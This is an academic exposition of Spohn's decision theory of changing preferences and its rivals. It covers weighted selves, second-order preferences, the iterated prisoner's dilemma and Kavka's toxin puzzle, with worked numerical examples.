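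The notion of superiority may explain nothing. The traveller says he should sleep on it because his morning self is superior, but he may have little reason to believe this except that it seems right to sleep on it. If so, the theory's recommendation only restates his intuition about what to do in different terms.

The rule's recommendation also depends on probabilities and costs. In an example worked out here, let q be the chance that the traveller's excitement will fade overnight, and c the cost of waiting, such as losing a discount that expires at midnight. Committing tonight is worth 1 − q and sleeping on it is worth 1 − c, so he should sleep on it only if q is greater than c. If q is 0.1 and c is 0.2, committing is worth 0.9 and waiting 0.8, so he should commit tonight even if he regards his morning self as superior.

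Judging his morning preferences superior also commits him in other decisions. If he mistrusts his evening enthusiasm for the trip, he should also mistrust his evening enthusiasm for a new sofa. If he mistrusts all evening moods, he should also sleep on it before cancelling a trip in a fit of gloom. Someone who treats his morning preferences as superior only when it suits him doesn't have the attitude that the rule requires.

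He can't use the rule to check whether his judgement of superiority is a good one. A cult member may regard further indoctrination as favourable and doubt as unfavourable, and under the rule he should then avoid his old friends. Spohn accepts this limitation and hopes that a precise account of what such judgements lead to will help people who argue about which of them are right. It still seems to me a real limitation, because most people who ask whether they should try to become different are asking for help with that judgement.

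### Weighing the selves

Another objection is that superiority is all or nothing, so a self that the agent considers very slightly inferior has no more influence on how she assesses its choices than one she finds appalling. For the woman choosing where to spend the year, a year in the country is worth 9.5 as long as she regards her country-loving self as incomparable with her present one. If she comes to think that self even slightly inferior, the value drops to 7.

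Spohn denies that an agent needs a finer evaluation of her possible selves. Without one, she can still make some trade-offs by weighing the chance and size of a loss against the drawbacks of preventing it, as in the example of the expiring discount. But she must first decide whose valuation to use, and the rule does not let her compromise between two single selves in that decision.

Richard Pettigrew, in his work on choosing for changing selves, does allow compromise. He proposes that an agent evaluate outcomes by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. If the woman gives equal weight to her present and later tastes, settling in the country after the change is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5 to her, and a year in the country is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 8.25 (this report's calculation). The value of the year falls smoothly from 9.5, with all the weight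 on her later self, to 7, with all of it on her present self.

Like Spohn's rule, the averages presuppose a common scale for the different selves. The agent must also choose the weights, and Pettigrew gives her considerable freedom in doing so. But he thinks she can owe something to her past selves, especially one whose sacrifices now benefit her. A doctor whose younger self gave up ten years to train might have some reason to consider that self's ambitions before she abandons medicine.

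The case of the hawkers is easy to resolve by weighing selves. If the traveller closes his mind, all his selves prefer what he does. If he listens, he may do something his earlier self dislikes, so listening is worse as long as the earlier self has some weight.

The brochure case is harder. Suppose that only the selves who will exist in a given course of events get weight in it. If the traveller commits himself tonight, he protects his desire for the trip, so his present and future selves both approve, and by this report's calculation the trip is worth 1 whatever their weights. Sleeping on the decision can't be worth more. The self who would have had second thoughts gets no weight, because he never exists. Spohn's rule takes that merely possible self into account through the positive counterpart, and this is a deeper difference between the two theories than whether weights come in degrees.

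Pettigrew's approach can still recommend sleeping on it if the traveller counts his past. Before he opened the brochure, he preferred staying at home, so that self values home at 1 and the trip at 0. Give his selves before the brochure, tonight and tomorrow the weights v, t and m, which add up to 1. Committing himself is worth t + m. If he sleeps on it, he has an even chance of taking the trip, worth t + m, and an even chance of staying at home, worth v + m. The average of these is

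$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t + v) + m$$

This is greater than t + m exactly when v is greater than t. So he should sleep on it if he gives more weight to his earlier self, who hadn't seen the brochure, than to his present self, who has just read it. He can hardly base this weighting on a debt, since his earlier self made no sacrifice. The natural reason for it is that he trusts his judgement less after a sales pitch, which is again a judgement of superiority, now expressed as a number.

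### Wanting to be a certain kind of agent

The trees of utilities may be incomplete in a simpler way. In their paper *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher, Lascarides and Benamara (2015) argue that the traveller in both stories also has an intrinsic preference not to act on impulse. This preference concerns the kind of agent he is while he decides. Spohn's trees cannot represent it because they attach utilities only to final outcomes.

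Their own model is a network of conditional preferences, which lists what the agent prefers about each variable given the values of any others that preference depends on. The traveller prefers being reasonable to being unreasonable. For the brochure, he prefers buying to not buying and, if he wants to be reasonable and to buy, he prefers waiting to not waiting. For the hawkers, he prefers not buying to buying and, if he wants to be reasonable and not to buy, he prefers not listening to listening. If he wakes up no longer wanting the trip, he replaces the outdated preference and keeps as many of the others as he consistently can.

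Cadilhac and colleagues also want to cover changes that an agent cannot foresee. In one example, a woman who has always preferred fish to soup tastes turmeric for the first time and comes to prefer soup that contains it. She could not have included turmeric in a tree of her later decisions, because she had never heard of it. In their model, she needs to represent only her current preferences and can add turmeric as a new variable when she discovers it.

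The suspicion that Spohn's theory merely restates the verdict applies even more strongly to this theory. The network lists the preference for waiting before buying separately instead of deriving it from the preference for being reasonable. It also has no probabilities or numerical utilities for these preferences, so we can't use it to work out how large a discount would justify booking tonight.

We can try to repair this by putting a number on impulsiveness (worked here). Suppose that buying the trip tonight lowers the traveller's utility by 0.6 because it would be impulsive, and that he otherwise plans as a sophisticated planner with his present utilities. He now values the trip at 1, so buying it tonight is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Sleeping on it is worth 0.5, because he has an even chance of still wanting the trip tomorrow. So he sleeps on it, without judging which self is superior. He also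 ignores the hawkers, since being talked into a purchase would only add to his loss.

But suppose he is 90% sure that his excitement will have gone by morning. By his present utilities, sleeping on it is then worth only 0.1, because he will probably miss a trip he now wants, while committing himself is still worth 0.4. On this calculation, he should book at once because his desire probably won't last, which seems backwards. On Spohn's rule, sleeping on it remains worth 1 and committing himself falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so his reason to wait gets stronger as his excitement seems less likely to last.

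A defender could let the disutility of impulsiveness rise with the chance that the desire will fade. This would give the right result if the disutility always exceeded that chance. But it is hard to see why it would, unless the purchase is bad because the traveller's calmer self would reject it. The calmer self would then have special authority over the decision, and Spohn's superiority relation represents that authority.

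Economists have a more developed account of caring about one's own preferences. In Ji (2025), *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, an agent prefers "preferring x to y" to "preferring y to x" if she values willingly giving up y for x more than willingly giving up x for y. Ji (2026), *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, extends this to someone who evaluates choices both by their outcomes and by what they reveal about the chooser. Ji opens that paper by asking his wife, who is upset about the unwashed dishes, why she didn't just tell him to wash them, and she answers that he should want to wash them.

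Suppose clean dishes are worth 5 to her, and his washing them of his own accord is worth another 3. If she tells him to wash them, he certainly will, and she gets 5. If she says nothing, he will wash them with probability p, so her expected utility is 8p, leaving aside any further disappointment if he doesn't. She should say nothing only if p is above 0.625. Ji proves that, within expected utility theory, his axioms let us identify an evaluator's preference over outcomes and her second-order preference separately. He also treats temptation and self-control as a special case, in which achieving the best outcome can conflict with making the best choice.

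Second-order preferences of this kind come in degrees, which would help Spohn soften the all-or-nothing character of superiority. An observer can also infer them from the person's other choices, which would provide evidence about superiority from outside the decision at hand. But second-order preferences can't replace superiority, because a person can want to have a preference without trusting it as a guide. A man whose doctor has put him on steamed fish may badly want to prefer it to steak without thinking that people who do are better judges of food. If he treated his wish as a judgement of superiority and turned down a pill that would give him the new taste, Spohn's rule would require him to assess tonight's steak by the taste he had declined to acquire.

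## Changing one's utilities by insight: the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the toxin puzzle

An agent who follows Spohn's rule can plan around a later self she considers inferior, but she still expects that self to act on its own preferences. For a few problems, Spohn tentatively suggests that when an agent sees that her later situation will be a trap, this insight alone should lead her to change her utilities. His main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

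### Why rational players seem bound to defect

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table gives one player's utilities (the numbers are ours), and the other player's are symmetric.

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting is better for her whatever he does. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability q, her expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting, so she expects to gain 1 + q by defecting. The same is true for him. Both therefore defect and get 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

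Spohn provisionally accepts this conclusion for a game played only once. But if the players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, backward induction implies that both will defect in every round, even though it seems sensible for her to cooperate early on so that he will keep cooperating too. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both will defect. Since they know this in round 99, they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first round. They each end up with 100 instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating throughout.

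People don't seem to play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry mentions informal experiments by Howard Raiffa around 1950 in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as the argument implies they would. Spohn, in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls it a scandal that there is still no fully rational account of cooperation in such games.

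Spohn considers several ways players could come to cooperate. If the game never ends, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but real players know that they will not play more than, say, a million rounds. Cooperation can also start if each player suspects that the other is slightly irrational. But he thinks that if cooperation is rational for people like us, it should be all the more rational for players who are perfectly rational and know it. An authority could punish defection, but this would change the players' utilities so that they were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

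### The trap

Suppose that before the second round, the player believes there is a probability of 0.8 that the other player will do the same as she does in that round. By the utilities in the table, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 (worked here). In general, if r is the probability that he does the same, cooperating is better when

$$3r > r + 5(1 - r), \quad \text{that is, when } r > \tfrac{5}{7}$$

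But when the round comes, she has to treat his choice as a fact that doesn't depend on hers. She now assigns the same probability q to his cooperating whichever option she takes, so she prefers to defect. Spohn calls this a "perspectival trap". She falls into it again in every round because, as time passes, each later choice becomes her present one.

It is also unclear how she could rationally believe in the correlation. On Spohn's view, a rational player's decision situation determines what she does, so the players' later actions can be correlated only if their later decision situations are. If these situations could differ only in their probabilities, a player would have a reason to cooperate in one round only if she believed in a correlation in the rounds after it. That belief would depend on still later rounds, and there are none after the last round. Spohn therefore allows the later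 situations to differ in their utilities too.

The player judges that she will be in an inferior situation when she next has to choose. In the superior situation, cooperating and defecting would have the same values as from her earlier point of view, 2.4 and 1.8. Under Spohn's general rule, this judgement would affect only how she assesses her later choice, and she would still expect to defect. He adds that the judgement should also move her into the superior situation, which he calls a law of rational utility change.

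Suppose that when she has to choose, she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 to her and defecting 3. To bring these figures to 2.4 and 1.8, she can add 0.9 to both outcomes in which she cooperates and subtract 1.2 from both outcomes in which she defects (worked here):

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| She defects | 3.8 | −0.2 |

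Cooperating is now better for her whatever he does. If he revises his utilities in the same way, both will cooperate even in the last round, so the backward-induction argument fails at its first step.

In the first round she doesn't believe that their choices are correlated, but Spohn thinks that her choice there may strengthen or weaken the correlation she expects later. Suppose that cooperating now would keep the correlation at 0.8, while defecting now would lead both players to defect from then on. By her original utilities, each later round is worth 2.4 if she cooperates now and 1 if she defects. By cooperating now she loses 1 + q, which is at most 2, and gains 1.4 in every later round. She should therefore cooperate if at least two more rounds will follow.

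Spohn describes the argument as a kind of bootstrapping. Believing in the correlation makes the law apply, and because rational players follow the law, the belief is reasonable. But players who begin with a weaker belief can be just as consistent. If they give a probability of only 0.6 to acting alike, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6 even from the earlier point of view. They see no trap, keep their utilities and defect. Spohn says that rational players should begin by believing in a strong correlation, but his argument seems to show only that they may.

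His objection to the punishing authority also partly applies to his own proposal, since players with the revised utilities are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma either. In his proposal, however, the players' own rationality is supposed to produce the change. This answers the objection well only if the law is part of rationality.

### Why the change is genuine

The figures 2.4 and 1.8 look like expected utilities. In a frame that contains only the player's own action, one might suppose that she had just changed her mind about what the other player would do, and that the change in her utilities was only apparent.

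To explain the change in this way, we would need a wider frame in which her original utilities and her beliefs at the time of choice produce the new figures. Cooperating is worth 3q, which equals 2.4 only if q is 0.8. Defecting is worth 1 + 4q, which equals 1.8 only if q is 0.2. She can't assign both probabilities to his cooperating, because she now thinks that his choice is independent of hers. A belief that their choices are correlated would produce both figures, but she no longer has that belief about the present round.

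The second table shows the same thing more directly. The utilities of its four outcomes have changed, even though each outcome already specifies what both players do. No belief about the other player's action could explain this, so the change is genuine by Spohn's definition. Spohn says that the law covers more than changes in expected utility that result from changes in probability.

Still, the change comes from a belief, the player's insight that she is in a trap. It would therefore be extrinsic by Spohn's 2009 definition, like the mourner's loss of interest in parties. But unlike the mourner, who simply finds that he has changed, the player is supposed to change her utilities because she has a reason to.

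### The toxin puzzle

Spohn applies the same idea to a puzzle about intentions from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention, and if he does, the money will be in his account by morning. He doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

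He realizes that getting rich this way is harder than it seemed, because he will have no reason to drink the toxin once the money is settled. If he knows that he won't drink it, he can't intend to. The contract also rules out artificial incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink, and tricks such as having a hypnotist implant the intention. Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional", because our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

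We assign the money a utility of 100 and the illness −10. In the evening, intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, while doing neither is worth 0. By the afternoon, if he has the money, drinking is worth 90 and abstaining 100. If he doesn't have it, drinking is worth −10 and abstaining 0. Either way, he gains 10 by abstaining.

On Spohn's proposal, the man sees this trap in advance and raises the value of drinking relative to abstaining. An increase of more than 10 would make him prefer to drink, and he could then honestly intend to do so. The change is again genuine, because the outcomes already specify whether he has the money and whether he drinks. A resolute chooser would also drink, but by refusing to reconsider, whereas Spohn's man could reconsider just before drinking and still prefer to drink.

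But if insight can change his utilities in the evening, it is not obvious why it couldn't change them back in the morning. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) describes a similar conflict in Newcomb's problem. The player wants the temperament of someone who takes only the opaque box, so that the predictor will fill it, and then wants an unplanned change of temperament so that she can take both. If the man with the toxin expects such a change by the afternoon, he doesn't have the required intention at midnight.

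Spohn could reply that his law permits only moves to a superior situation, and that changing back would be a decline. But this reply works only if the man still regards changing back as a decline once the money is safely in his account, and he might well not.

### Evaluation and motivation

A more general objection is that nobody can change their utilities at will. If Kavka is right that we can't simply decide to intend something, it would be surprising if we could simply decide to want it. Spohn admits that the change he proposes may seem as miraculous as resolute choice.

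His reply draws on Anna Kusser's 1989 work, which distinguishes three aspects of utility. A person's evaluation is what she sincerely says is desirable. Her motivation shows in what she does, and her satisfaction shows in how pleasant she finds the result. Decision theorists usually represent all three with one number, but the three can differ. An addict may think it best to abstain but still take the drug and get little pleasure from it.

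Spohn's law concerns only evaluation. He holds that when someone judges that her evaluation should be different, it thereby changes, but her motivation may not follow. He thinks it should follow easily in the prisoner's dilemma and less easily in the toxin puzzle, since drinking the toxin takes real effort. Someone who overeats out of frustration may see that eating won't help, and so judge it worse, yet be unable to stop.

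This makes the law more plausible but less useful for the puzzles. The scanner detects intentions, and on Kavka's account an intention is a disposition to act. A man who sincerely judges that drinking the toxin would be better, but has no motivation to drink it, will not get the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose evaluation has changed but whose motivation has not will judge cooperation better and still defect. Spohn needs motivation to follow evaluation in these cases, and he says little about why it would.

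Judging that one should value something more also seems different from valuing it more. The man on a diet of steamed fish may believe that he should prefer fish to steak, and sincerely add that he doesn't.

If the aspects of utility differ, we also have to ask which of them U represents. To predict what the overeater will do, U has to represent her motivation, which hasn't changed. But if U represents what she thinks best, it has genuinely changed. Spohn leaves building these different aspects into his theory as an open task.

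### Decisions as causes

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, again defends drinking the toxin, but with a different argument. Ordinary decision models include the agent's actions and the events she has beliefs about, but not the decision that causes her to act. His "reflexive decision model" adds this decision as a separate variable, whose values are the agent's possible combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions.

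In the toxin puzzle, the timing of the decision is crucial. If the man decides only when he is standing in front of the glass, his decision can't affect the scanner and he should abstain. If he decides before midnight, his decision causes both the scanner's reading and his later action:

$$\text{scanner reading} \leftarrow \text{decision} \rightarrow \text{drinking}$$

With the same numbers as before, deciding to drink is worth 100 − 10 = 90 and deciding not to drink is worth 0, so he should decide to drink.

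Spohn then removes the decision variable to recover an ordinary model. Normally, when we leave out a common cause of two variables, we draw an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one. Here it would run from the scanner to the drinking. But an agent deliberating about an action treats it as uncaused, so the model would lose this arrow and no longer show the connection. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the drinking to the scanner. It represents the decision that causes both, and doesn't mean that drinking affects the past. With this arrow, drinking is worth 90 and abstaining 0 in the ordinary model too.

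This model doesn't need a change of utility. Spohn gives the same utility function to the reflexive model and the ordinary model derived from it. The difference is in the probabilities. In the 1999 account, the agent lost her belief in the correlation when she came to choose, so she had to preserve its effect in her utilities. In the 2012 account, she decides while her decision can still influence the scanner, so she can use the correlation directly.

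However, the decision has to last. Spohn says that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, which brings the theory closer to resolute choice. If the man deliberates again in the afternoon with his original utilities, he will not drink the toxin. So someone who can't help reconsidering would still need the change of utility that Spohn proposed in 1999.

The reflexive model is less convincing for Newcomb's problem, where the player seems to start deliberating only after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. Spohn suggests that a rational player was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before ever thinking about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

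He does not recommend acting on every correlation. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, he sees no point in abstaining. But if the desire itself caused cancer, he says a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. This sounds like another demand to change what one wants, although he may mean only the intention to smoke, since his decision variable combines desires and intentions.

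The 2012 paper does not discuss the prisoner's dilemma, but Spohn had already extended his reflexive approach to it in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), where he argues that cooperation can be rational. The step from the toxin puzzle to the dilemma is not straightforward. Spohn notes in the 2012 paper that people's faces and gestures often reveal their intentions. Suppose one player's face reveals her decision, and the other player matches it with probability 0.8. By her original utilities, cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8 (calculated here), so she should cooperate without changing them. But her decision now influences his choice, which the standard dilemma rules out. He would also need a reason to match her cooperation, since by his own original utilities he would get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.
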